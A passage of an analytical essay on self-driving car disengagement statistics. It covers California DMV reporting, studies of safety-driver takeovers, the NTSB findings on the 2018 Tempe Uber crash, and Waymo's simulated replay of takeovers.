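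These objections are sound, but the companies raising them had a stake in the matter. A year earlier, Waymo had celebrated halving its disengagement rate from 0.18 to 0.09, and wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling varied situations. In 2019 the rate fell again, but only by a sixth. The rule gave companies a field for explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomy, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections "come across as disingenuous" because they were not explaining those circumstances adequately.

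### The figures for 2025

By 2025 the largest test fleets had improved on the best rates of 2019, or at least one of them had clearly done so. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, gives these figures from the DMV's data:

| Company, 2025 | Autonomous test miles | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
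| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro, which was preparing a robotaxi with Uber, drove 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024. Its disengagement rate more than tripled in 2025, and the counts, 103 disengagements in 2024 and 244 in 2025, are too large for chance to explain the increase. Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against an Uber ballot measure to limit the company's liability, took the figures as proof that the cars were not ready.

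The software may not have improved, but the filings do not establish that. A company that prepares to carry passengers may well send its cars to busier streets and tell its drivers to be more careful, and either change would raise the disengagement rate even if the software stayed the same. Nuro's result for 2024 was almost the same as the 2,022 miles per disengagement it reported for 2019, when it was working on a delivery service, but few people would conclude that its software had not improved in those five years.

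Waymo reported 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020, according to Crowe (2021) in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. That was over 50% more than in 2025, even though by then Waymo was carrying passengers with no human driver. Chance may explain part of the gap, since at one disengagement per 30,000 miles, a million miles yields only about 33 disengagements.

The exemption for deployment probably explains more. Once a company trusts its software on certain streets, it can drive there under a deployment permit, which does not require it to report disengagements. That leaves new vehicles, new software and unfamiliar roads for the test fleet, so a company's test record could get worse as its product improves.

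Zoox reported about three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo, and this gap is also larger than chance would produce. Zoox's 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles are consistent with a rate of one every 39,000 to 99,000 miles, while the range for Waymo is about 17,000 to 22,000. It would still be rash to conclude that Zoox had the better self-driving system without knowing which takeovers each company left out.

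### Mining the descriptions

Companies filed descriptions of what caused takeovers as well as rates. The descriptions look more promising to researchers because they might show what the systems get wrong, even if the totals are unreliable.

Until 2017 each company used its own report layout, and many reports were scans. For *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) had to straighten the images and run character recognition before they could read seven years of filings.

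A more serious obstacle was that many companies reused the same descriptions. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found 312 different descriptions in 6,584 reports from 2023, with a recognisable template for each manufacturer. Zhang and colleagues dropped all of Apple's and Uber's records and every description shorter than five words. One of Uber's descriptions read "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", which gives no cause and, on a strict reading of the rule, describes an event that Uber did not have to report.

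In *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025) kept such records when they sorted 39,273 disengagements from 2018 to 2022 into six classes. The largest class, with 39%, was labelled only "operator takeover". Ward summarises another study that tried to turn the reports into simulator test scenarios, but the descriptions were too repetitive, and many lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what had happened.

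Even a full-sentence description of a takeover may reflect the company's form more than the event. Khan and colleagues note that safety drivers wrote their descriptions in response to their employers' prompts. The prompts differed widely between companies, and some changed between 2022 and 2023. When a company adds a drop-down menu to its form, its reports can appear to show a new kind of failure.

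### Whose errors the causes describe

Khan and colleagues read each distinct description from 2022 and 2023 and assigned it to one of seven categories. Six matched the steps of automated driving, from working out where the car is to steering it, and the seventh covered outside factors. They weighted each description by the number of reports that used it. Across both years, the most common category was errors in predicting what other road users would do, which accounted for 24% of reports with a known cause.

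The share of prediction errors reflects Apple's reports rather than the state of self-driving technology in general. Apple filed 73% of all reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Khan and colleagues classified a quarter of Apple's 2022 reports and 60% of its 2023 reports as prediction errors. Together these come to about 3,400 reports, or some 97% of all the prediction errors in the dataset. Without Apple, the share of prediction errors falls from 24% to roughly 2%.

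Apple also accounts for most of the apparent change from year to year. Planning errors fell from 30% of all reports to 9%, mainly because they fell from 32% to 8% of Apple's reports, which dominated the total. Apple may have fixed its planner or changed its prompts, but the drop doesn't show that the industry as a whole got better at planning.

Ward used a more automated method on the 2023 reports and reached a similar conclusion, probably for the same reason. He had software find ten recurring topics in the 312 descriptions, grouped the descriptions into eight clusters by their mix of topics, and named each cluster after looking at its most common words. One cluster covered 54% of all reports. In 1,926 of the reports in that cluster, the stated cause was a wrong prediction that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan, and Ward concludes that companies need to work on how an error in one component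 affects another. That count is close to 1,916, which is 60% of Apple's reports for that year, so the main finding seems likely to rest on a few sentences that one company pasted many times.

When every company has its own template, clustering by vocabulary can also group descriptions by who wrote them instead of by type of failure. In one of Ward's clusters, 76 of the descriptions contain the words "pedal" and "pressed", which may be for either reason. Khan and colleagues found that Bosch, a newcomer, supplied 45% of that year's distinct descriptions but only a small share of the reports.

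Repetition also inflates the measured accuracy of software that classifies the reports. Khan and colleagues gave a large language model examples from 2022 and asked it to categorise the reports from 2023. It agreed with the human reviewers on 95% of reports, but when each distinct description was counted only once, agreement fell to between 74% and 78%, depending on how many examples the model received. The higher score counts some sentences hundreds of times. The model still did far better than two older methods of text classification, which scored 34% and 49% on distinct descriptions, so such tools would be useful if companies wrote more informative descriptions.

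Data pooled over several years have the same flaw. In the dataset of Kohanpour and colleagues, Toyota, Apple, Mercedes-Benz and Lyft account for 70% of the disengagements from 2018 to 2022 and Waymo for under 3%, although Waymo drove half of the state's autonomous test miles in 2019. A table of causes built from such data mostly reflects small programmes with low reporting thresholds.

### Fitting a trend to each company

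One way around the pooling problem is to analyse companies separately. Since December 2017 the filings have included the exact date of each disengagement, and *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* uses those dates to estimate how the rates of four companies changed over two years. The study treats disengagements as a Poisson process whose rate can vary:

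expected disengagements of a car on day t = λ(t) × thousands of miles it drove that day

Here λ(t) is the company's disengagement rate per 1,000 miles on that day. Using a rate distinguishes cars that disengage more per mile from those that disengage more because they drive more. The researchers fitted three curves from software engineering to λ(t), plus a flexible curve that can follow almost any pattern. They had only monthly mileage, so they spread each car's miles evenly over the days of the month.

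Waymo's disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05, and Cruise's from about 0.2 to 0.05. Zoox's stayed flat at about 0.6. Pony AI's appeared to fall from 10 to 0.1, but all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day, so the study's uncertainty bands for Pony AI are wide.

The researchers also tested whether some cars in a fleet disengaged more than others, and found almost no sign of it. But the test would probably miss all but very large differences, because Waymo averaged fewer than two disengagements per car over the two years and Cruise only half of one. The result is therefore weak evidence that a company's rate reflects its software rather than a few faulty vehicles.

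The study takes a falling λ(t) to mean a more reliable system. That inference holds only if the drivers, the roads and the company's definition of a disengagement stay the same. The researchers acknowledge that they had no data on speed or type of street. They can say with some confidence that Waymo and Cruise reported fewer disengagements per mile over time, but the reason is open to interpretation.

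### What survives the differences in reporting

People initiate most reported disengagements. This is the clearest example of a finding that deserves more trust because it appears in different years, under different filters and with different companies in the majority. People initiated 75% of disengagements in the study of 5,731 events from 2014 to 2018 mentioned earlier, 77% in Kohanpour and colleagues' study, over 80% in Zhang and colleagues' and 86% in Khan and colleagues'. Some of these studies include Apple and others don't, but this has little effect on the share.

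The result holds for the companies' combined data, but not for every company. In Waymo's 2015 period, drivers initiated only a fifth of the reported disengagements. Motional attributed at least 90% of its reports in both 2022 and 2023 to hardware, software or system performance, although malfunctions are a minority across the industry.

Zhang and colleagues had three students mark the causes and effects in a sample of disengagement descriptions, then trained a language model on that sample to label the rest. The model scored 0.90 on a measure that combines missed and false labels, where 1 is perfect. Drivers initiated 2,291 (97%) of the 2,362 disengagements traced to control (roughly, how the car steers, brakes and accelerates). The software itself initiated 35% of those traced to planning.

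The contrast makes sense because software can detect when a planner runs out of time or is not ready ("motion planning timed out" is a typical description), but it usually has no such signal when a car brakes too late. Differences in reporting thresholds could shift both percentages, but they seem unlikely to create a gap this wide. The gap supports the earlier point that automatic disengagements reveal only the problems that software can detect. A count restricted to them would miss nearly all the control problems.

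Claims about trends are less reliable. The study of filings from 2014 to 2018 found that system-initiated disengagements had become slightly more common relative to driver-initiated ones. A later study, which used data up to 2019, found that system-initiated disengagements declined with experience while driver-initiated ones stayed frequent. Waymo's 2016 filing closely fits the later study's finding, but it covers only one company. Because the mix of companies changed every year, both studies may be correct about their data without showing how any particular system developed.

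Claims about types of road have even weaker support. A study that Ward cites compared disengagements initiated by the system with those initiated by people. Ward cites it as finding that systems are less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways, and suggests that cities may pose fewer unforeseen problems to the software. But if drivers step in more readily on city streets, the system's share of disengagements there falls, however badly it drives. Comparing the roads requires the miles driven on each. In Khan and colleagues' data, streets accounted for about 60% of disengagements in 2022 and 24% in 2023, but without those miles we can't tell whether the cars improved on streets or shifted to freeways.

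Very large changes within a single company are more informative. Zoox reported about 0.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2018 and 2019 and 0.016 in 2025, a 36-fold fall over more than a million miles of driving. Chance does not explain that fall, and easier roads alone probably don't either. But it is not strong evidence of better software, because Apple's reports show that a new definition of disengagement can produce a far larger fall.

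## When people take over, and when they fail to

People start most reported disengagements, so what makes them step in matters. In most laboratory research on takeovers, the car prompts the driver to take over and the researchers time the response. A safety driver usually has to decide without a prompt. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) notes that little research covers such voluntary takeovers. In its experiment, drivers' responses varied more in voluntary takeovers than in mandatory ones.

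### What moves the takeover threshold

Earlier failures can make people more willing to take over. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 university students computer-generated videos of a self-driving car approaching a hazard, such as a broken-down truck. Each video paused for nine seconds before the car reacted, and the students said whether they would like to take over. They then saw what the car did and could change their answer. One group began with ten videos in which the car handled the hazard, and the other with ten in which it failed. Both groups then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed once, four times or six times, depending on the session.

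In both groups, the trust students reported soon reflected how well the car was doing, but their takeover decisions still depended on the first ten videos. The group that had started with successes made the correct decision significantly more often, either declining to take over when the car would succeed or taking over when it would fail.

More agreement may only mean fewer takeovers, not better judgment. In the session with a single failure, a student who never took over would agree with the car in 19 of the 20 later videos. In the earlier model's terms, the agreement score rises both when people catch more failures (a higher h) and when they interrupt fewer scares (a lower f), so it does not separate the two. The students also had nothing to lose by answering wrongly. Still, if safety drivers behave the same way, a driver who has spent a week with faulty software may keep interrupting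 the repaired version.

Trust seems to build quickly on real roads. In *Do you trust me?*, participants spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself, although an experimenter in the back seat was secretly helping to control it. When the car later swerved to avoid a sudden hazard, most participants did not intervene. The researchers infer that participants trusted the car, though they did not check this with a questionnaire. But the car was already avoiding the hazard, so leaving it alone was reasonable. The result does not show what participants would have done if the car had driven straight on.

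The researchers also cite earlier studies in which people who trusted automation more took longer to take over or did nothing, while less trusting people were more likely to step in during critical manoeuvres. This fits the idea that trust raises the takeover threshold.

Drivers who are doing another task when the car fails may return to that task instead of taking over. In the simulator study *Under pressure*, people did a word search while the car drove. Six of them, fewer than one in five, resumed control after a silent failure, in which the turn signals stopped working. Nine did so after an explicit failure, a difference that could easily be chance. But 32 drivers went back to the word search after interrupting it for the silent failure, compared with 24 after the explicit one, a statistically significant difference. Many of those who did not take over after the silent failure may not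 have noticed it, and others may have thought that a car without turn signals could still steer and brake well enough.

The car's driving style probably matters too. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) summarises research that attributes voluntary takeovers to a lack of trust, and finds that trust erodes when a car drives unlike a human. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* surveyed 277 drivers in Hefei and found that those who considered automated driving useful and easy to use were less inclined to take over in scenarios about road and weather conditions. The survey measured stated intentions, and people may act differently at the wheel.

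All this evidence points in the same direction, but it comes from students and ordinary drivers, whose job is not to watch for faults. It also doesn't show how far h and f move. To measure that, researchers would have to show trained safety drivers a known mixture of failures and scares and report the takeovers for each separately. They could adapt Ayoub and colleagues' design.

### Would two people take over in the same scene?

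To find out how far drivers agree, researchers could show many people the same scene and ask each whether to take over.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, came close to this but asked about risk. They had 2,164 people watch videos of 105 scripted motorway events, such as a car merging in front of the automated vehicle and braking hard. The researchers cut each event into short clips, and viewers rated the most dangerous moment in each clip. Between 200 and 300 people rated each event.

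The researchers used these ratings to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell during each event. They checked the method on nine events from a simulator study in which 25 people had rated the risk continuously. The estimated curves differed from the recorded ones by an average of 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The curves also show that two clips with the same peak risk can differ greatly in how long the risk stays high. A driver who reacts to sudden alarm and one who reacts to prolonged unease might therefore take over in different scenes.

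But each curve describes a typical viewer, while a test car has a particular person at the wheel. An average rating of 5 could mean that everyone chose 5, or that half chose 2 and half chose 8. In the second case, whether a takeover happens depends mainly on who is on shift.

An experiment on agreement would also need to report more than how often people make the same choice. If the cautious driver in the earlier model took over whenever the relaxed one did, they would make the same choice in 72% of the failures and scares they met, mostly because both would do nothing. But the relaxed driver would make only 12% of the cautious driver's takeovers.

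Companies could instead ask a panel to review takeovers afterwards, but what the driver did may influence the reviewers. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), people watched real videos of risky automated driving. They rated the scenes as slightly riskier when the driver had intervened (4.65 against 4.47), and they held the car more responsible (5.24 against 4.30), although the second difference was marginally significant. The videos with and without interventions showed different scenes, so the drivers may have intervened in the riskier ones. Viewers may also treat an intervention as evidence that the situation was dangerous. A panel could avoid this by watching clips that stop before the driver acts, as Ayoub and colleagues' videos did.

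### What drivers correct on ordinary roads

Field studies capture takeovers that have real consequences, but researchers usually have to guess why the driver took over. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) describes two such studies. Both used MIT recordings of people driving with Tesla's Autopilot or Cadillac's Super Cruise, and neither had the drivers' own explanations. One study sorted 739 driver-initiated takeovers into normal, braking, accelerating and evasive, and the other labelled 428 disengagements by hand.

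Schwager and colleagues therefore asked drivers to record a voice note after every intervention, describing the situation, their reason for intervening and what they had wanted the car to do. The drivers were company staff who were lent Porsches for a week of commuting. The system controlled only the speed, following speed limits, slowing for curves and keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. The final data cover 17 drivers and 3,335 interventions, an average of one every 1.7 minutes.

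With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the interventions came from personal preference. Another 27.7% were for traffic situations that the system was not designed to handle, such as red lights. Only 12.3% corrected wrong information from the sensors or the map, and 2.3% were accidental.

The drivers' most common preference was a different speed on a straight road, and in nearly two-thirds of those cases they set it slightly above the legal limit. If acceptable driving means obeying the speed limit, these interventions show the drivers' failures rather than the system's.

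The drivers also differed a great deal. Six of the 17 made over 80% of the interventions to delay slowing for a lower speed limit, while two never set the speed above the limit. Differences in their routes account for some of the variation, but most commutes probably include a few changes of speed limit.

Drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied with the system (a rank correlation of −0.60). Interventions in situations the system was not designed to handle were not significantly related to satisfaction, perhaps because drivers did not blame the system for them. With only 17 drivers, these correlations are imprecise, but they suggest that how often these drivers took over is a better measure of annoyance than of danger.

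To study more urgent takeovers, Wang and Zhou searched their recordings for small safety margins, unusual vehicle motion and strong driver reactions, and reviewed 749 safety-critical cases. In 43% the car was rapidly closing in on a vehicle in its path, and in 11% another vehicle had suddenly cut in.

In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the logged data, appeared in the data late, or did not match the data. These cases are good candidates for necessary takeovers, although the recordings do not show whether a sensor, the tracking software or something else was at fault.

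The danger of a collision often peaks after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than it had in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A safety driver therefore has to take over early enough for the brakes to work, which sometimes means acting before it is clear whether the software would have coped.

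### Reaction times in the filings

California's filings seem to show directly how alert safety drivers are. In its report for 2016, Waymo said drivers took an average of 0.90 seconds to take control, and one second or less in the vast majority of cases.

This average covers only the roughly 45 disengagements that year in which the car detected a failure and alerted the driver with a sound and a visual signal. The state asked for the time between the alert and the driver taking control. When a driver takes over because the car is approaching a pedestrian too fast, there is no alert to measure from. The relevant delay would start when a competent driver would have noticed the problem, and someone would have to work out that moment from the recordings.

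The 0.90 seconds measures how fast Waymo's drivers responded to an alert from the car. It is little evidence of how well they were watching, because an alert also regains the attention of a driver who has looked away. The figure is also only a rough measure of response time. One of the times in the filing is 0.1 seconds, which is too short for a person to hear a sound and react, so that driver had probably begun to take over before the alert.

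Average takeover times also vary between companies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on takeover times, cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Another analysis, of 520 cases from the research literature, found averages between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds. According to the review, there is no agreed takeover time for all situations. Drivers tend to respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they are doing a demanding second task, and times from simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars. A difference between two companies' averages may therefore be due more to the kind of alert than to the quality of the drivers.

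### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented missed takeover happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

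| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, not in the SUV's path | Still looking down |
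| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane; planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent; held back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| about 1 | Still holding back | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the steering wheel |

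The system detected the pedestrian early but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect her steady movement across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The failure was a misjudgment in the sense used earlier, because the system reported no sensor fault.

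The engineers had added the one-second pause to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take control, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the strongest braking the engineers allowed could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the car would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

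Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the view and the street lighting was sufficient. It calculated that the operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to avoid hitting her.

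The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she looked down towards where she had put the phone 34% of the time. The longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later.

Common measures of takeovers would have made this event look better than it was. The operator took over 0.02 seconds before impact, so a log that recorded only the switch to manual control would show an ordinary takeover. She took over 0.18 seconds after the alert, a fifth of Waymo's average time, because she had already looked up and seen the pedestrian. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken three seconds to respond to a disengagement warning.

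### How Uber had changed its supervision

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. This let it run more cars, but the driver occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and there was no longer a second person who might have noticed a hazard or seen the driver using a phone.

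Uber's rules banned phones and required operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. A camera in the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because the checks were so infrequent, more operators probably broke the policy without being caught.

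The operator in the crash was not an obvious risk. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times with the system in control, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance at the end of 2017. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

Her record is less surprising because inattention rarely has consequences. Suppose an operator has three seconds to catch a failure, and a single look at the road in that time is enough. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, but only seven of those glances lasted three seconds or longer, and none lasted more than 6.9. She would therefore have missed at most about one in six failures occurring at random moments in those minutes. The true risk was higher, since drivers usually need more than a glance to understand a situation and react. But with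 few failures to catch, even an operator this distracted could keep a good takeover count for a long time before anyone noticed.

### Fewer faults or less watching

A company whose takeover rate falls may have better software or less watchful drivers. Zhao and colleagues expected drivers to supervise less closely as the software improved. The NTSB cites supporting research, which found that people who monitor automated systems are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Investigators and researchers have found this complacency in air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship, among other settings.

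The evidence that it happens to trained safety drivers is much thinner. The NTSB called the Tempe operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. But her phone was already streaming the show before the car reached a public road that evening, so she can't have started it because the car was driving well on that trip. Complacency may have built up over earlier trips, or she may simply have broken a rule that nobody enforced. She was not the only operator who looked away, since 18 were caught with phones, but that count doesn't show whether operators looked away more often as the software improved. To find out, a company would have to track the same drivers' attention over months and through several versions of the software.

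After the crash, Uber began to collect data of this kind. It installed cameras that detect when the operator in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds, alert the operator immediately and send a report to a supervisor. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, expanded its training on distraction and had operators sign a separate phone policy. The NTSB said the cameras and the return to two operators began to address the problem, but it did not measure how much they helped.

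Records from driver-facing cameras would make takeover rates easier to interpret. If takeovers become rarer while drivers watch the road as much as before, better software is a more likely explanation. That explanation would still not be certain, because a driver can watch the road and yet trust the car too much to step in.

Putting a second person back in the car also changes the takeover rate. Suppose two people like the relaxed driver in the model watch independently, and either can prompt a takeover. They would miss 4% of failures instead of 20%, but they would interrupt nearly twice as many scares, and the takeover rate would rise from 0.80 to 1.27 per 1,000 miles. In practice the gain in safety would be smaller, because two people on the same dull route may lose concentration at the same time, and the passenger has to take notes and warn the driver. By the same arithmetic, a company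 that went from two operators to one, as Uber did in 2017, could cut its takeover rate by more than a third without improving the car.

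## What would have happened without the takeover

When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next. Engineers can estimate this by restarting the software in a simulator from just before the takeover, a method called counterfactual replay. An accurate replay would separate needless takeovers from necessary ones, so the result would depend much less on how nervous the driver was.

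Waymo was already replaying takeovers in simulation in 2016. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) includes replay among the "simulated deployments" the company uses to measure its software's overall performance. Schwall and colleagues at Waymo describe the method in detail and give results for the cars the company tested around Phoenix.

### How a replay works

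Engineers load the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover into the simulator. They feed the software the recorded sensor data and let it drive on for a few seconds. Schwall and colleagues used the version of the software that was on the car at the time. A newer version might have done better, but the result would have been misleading because Waymo had used those same takeovers to improve that version.

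The simulator then compares the car's simulated path with the recorded positions of other road users. If the car never overlaps with any of them, Waymo counts no contact. An overlap is only a potential collision, because the other road users were reacting to the safety driver's driving. In the earlier example of the car that slows for a pedestrian, the safety driver speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulator puts a slowing car into that recording, the vehicle behind may drive straight through it.

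When the simulated car's path overlaps with another road user's, Waymo replaces that road user's recorded movement with a model of how people avoid collisions. If the simulated car does something a person would not have expected, then after a response time, the modeled road user brakes or swerves as hard as a human could. Waymo calibrated these models on recorded human collisions and near-collisions, and has separate ones for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists.

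If the simulated car still touches someone, engineers estimate the severity from what it hit, how fast and at what angle. They use the classes of the ISO 26262 standard, which run from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possibly critical injuries). S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse. The estimate covers only the first impact.

The human models can remove a collision from the count but can't add one, because Waymo applies them only where paths overlap. Suppose another driver starts to merge into the car's lane, the safety driver swerves, and the other driver, startled, pulls back. In the replay the other driver still pulls back, even if the simulated car doesn't swerve, so the replay shows no contact where the two cars might have collided.

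### The contacts in Phoenix

Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with safety drivers in 2019, and another 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. There were 20 actual contacts, and another 27 takeovers led to contact when Waymo simulated the drive without the takeover. In two of the actual contacts, the safety driver had taken over before the impact and the simulation produced a worse collision, so the researchers counted those two as simulated, for totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

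| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist ran or walked into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. Safety drivers can prevent collisions with crossing vehicles, and apparently did, so those collisions appear almost entirely in simulation. Someone who looked only at the actual contacts would conclude that the cars' main problem was being hit from behind.

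Replay can also reveal patterns that a list of takeovers wouldn't show. In four of the simulated contacts, the car was slowing for a right turn where its lane was splitting or two lanes had just merged. Another driver tried to pass on the right, and the simulated car turned into their vehicle. Waymo keeps replayed takeovers in a library and tests later software on them, so engineers can check whether a new version handles these turns better.

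Schwall and colleagues stress that nearly all 47 events involved a mistake or violation by another road user. This helps determine who was to blame, but it doesn't show that the software drove as well as a competent human. In 27 of the events, a human in the same car avoided the contact. Waymo's safety drivers are better placed than most people to do so, since the company picks them for their good records and they can focus entirely on watching for trouble. The sample also favours these drivers, because a replay that ends in contact is by definition a case where the human did better than the simulated software.

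None of the contacts reached S2 or S3. Thirteen simulated contacts were S1, and five of those would probably have set off an airbag. Among the actual contacts, four were S1 and three set off an airbag. Even if every replay is accurate, 6.1 million miles without an S2 or S3 collision rule out only rates above about one per two million miles.

Some results depend heavily on what the researchers assumed about the other driver. In the head-on case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. The researchers assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to react. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a complete stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph.

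### At least 29,000 disengagements

Schwall and colleagues found simulated contact in fewer than one in a thousand of the Phoenix disengagements. They counted 29 simulated contacts, which implies more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average.

Waymo reported one disengagement every 13,200 miles in California in the same year, according to figures in The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*. Disengagements in Phoenix were therefore at least 60 times as frequent as those it reported in California.

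The two rates come from different cities and, more importantly, use different definitions. The Phoenix figure includes every disengagement, while California's rule covered only some, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo broke the rule. Since 29,000 is a minimum, the real gap could also be much larger than 60.

Waymo probably didn't use simulated contact as its only test for which disengagements to report. It reported disengagements in California at about 16 times the rate of simulated contacts in Phoenix, which was one every 210,000 miles. This fits Bloomfield and colleagues' estimate that roughly one in five of the manual disengagements Waymo reported ended in simulated contact. A draft of California's later rules would have barred companies from using simulation to decide which disengagements to report.

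The same estimate allows a rough comparison with Waymo's first filing, from when the company was still a Google project. Waymo's figures for that period imply about 69 reported driver takeovers in 424,331 miles. If one in five led to contact in simulation, that makes 13 or 14 contacts, or about one every 30,000 miles. By 2019 in Phoenix, simulated contacts were about one-seventh as frequent. Easier roads and changes to the simulator may explain part of the drop, but drivers' readiness to take over should affect the contact rate less than it affects an ordinary takeover rate.

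### Adding real and simulated contacts

As the earlier model showed, even a perfect replay flatters a car with an inattentive driver, because it counts only the failures that the driver catches (hs out of s). But if a failure means a contact, the failures that the driver misses appear in the log as real contacts. Adding them gives

simulated contacts + real contacts = hs + (1 − h)s = s

Adding the contacts that replay predicts to those that actually happened gives 0.49 + 0.01 for the cautious driver and 0.40 + 0.10 for the relaxed driver. Both equal 0.50, the true figure. This is the strongest argument for replay, since the same car would get the same score with either driver. But the sum works only for failures that show up in the log whether or not the driver steps in. If the car rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction and the driver lets it, the log contains neither a takeover nor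 a contact.

On this measure, Waymo's software would have had 47 contacts in about 6.2 million miles, or one every 130,000 miles. Schwall and colleagues warn against comparing such a figure with police-reported crashes, because it includes touches below 2 mph that nobody would report.

The best test of the prediction is to count contacts in cars without a safety driver. The 65,000 miles driven without one are a very small version of this test. Those cars should have had about 0.5 contacts at the rate predicted from the other miles, and they had one. With a single event, the true rate could be anything from a twentieth of the prediction to eleven times it. Waymo also chose the end date so that the data would include that collision, which further weakens the comparison.

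### How would the other driver have reacted?

Replaying an event without the takeover requires a model of how other people would have behaved. Schwall and colleagues used models that always give the same response to the same situation, but a real driver might brake in time when watching the road and too late when glancing at a phone. The researchers acknowledge that some of their simulated collisions might never have happened in reality, and that some events that ended harmlessly in simulation might have ended in a crash.

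These errors may not cancel out. Suppose that in each of 1,000 takeovers, the driver behind would have had a 2% chance of hitting the car if the safety driver had not intervened. We would expect 20 collisions, but a simulation using a typical attentive driver would show none, because that driver brakes in time in every case. In Phoenix, the replays showed no contact for at least 29,000 disengagements. If the average chance of contact in those was 0.1%, they would add at least 29 contacts and double the simulated total.

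Engineers can run each scene many times with different responses and record how often it ends in a collision. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) does this for test scenarios and gives each one a collision probability. Adding up these probabilities over all takeovers would give the expected number of collisions. Similarly, Waymo's filing for 2016 says its simulator could create thousands of variations on a takeover, with road users moving at different times, speeds and angles. Schwall and colleagues used one response per scene for simplicity and transparency, and mention probabilities as a possible improvement.

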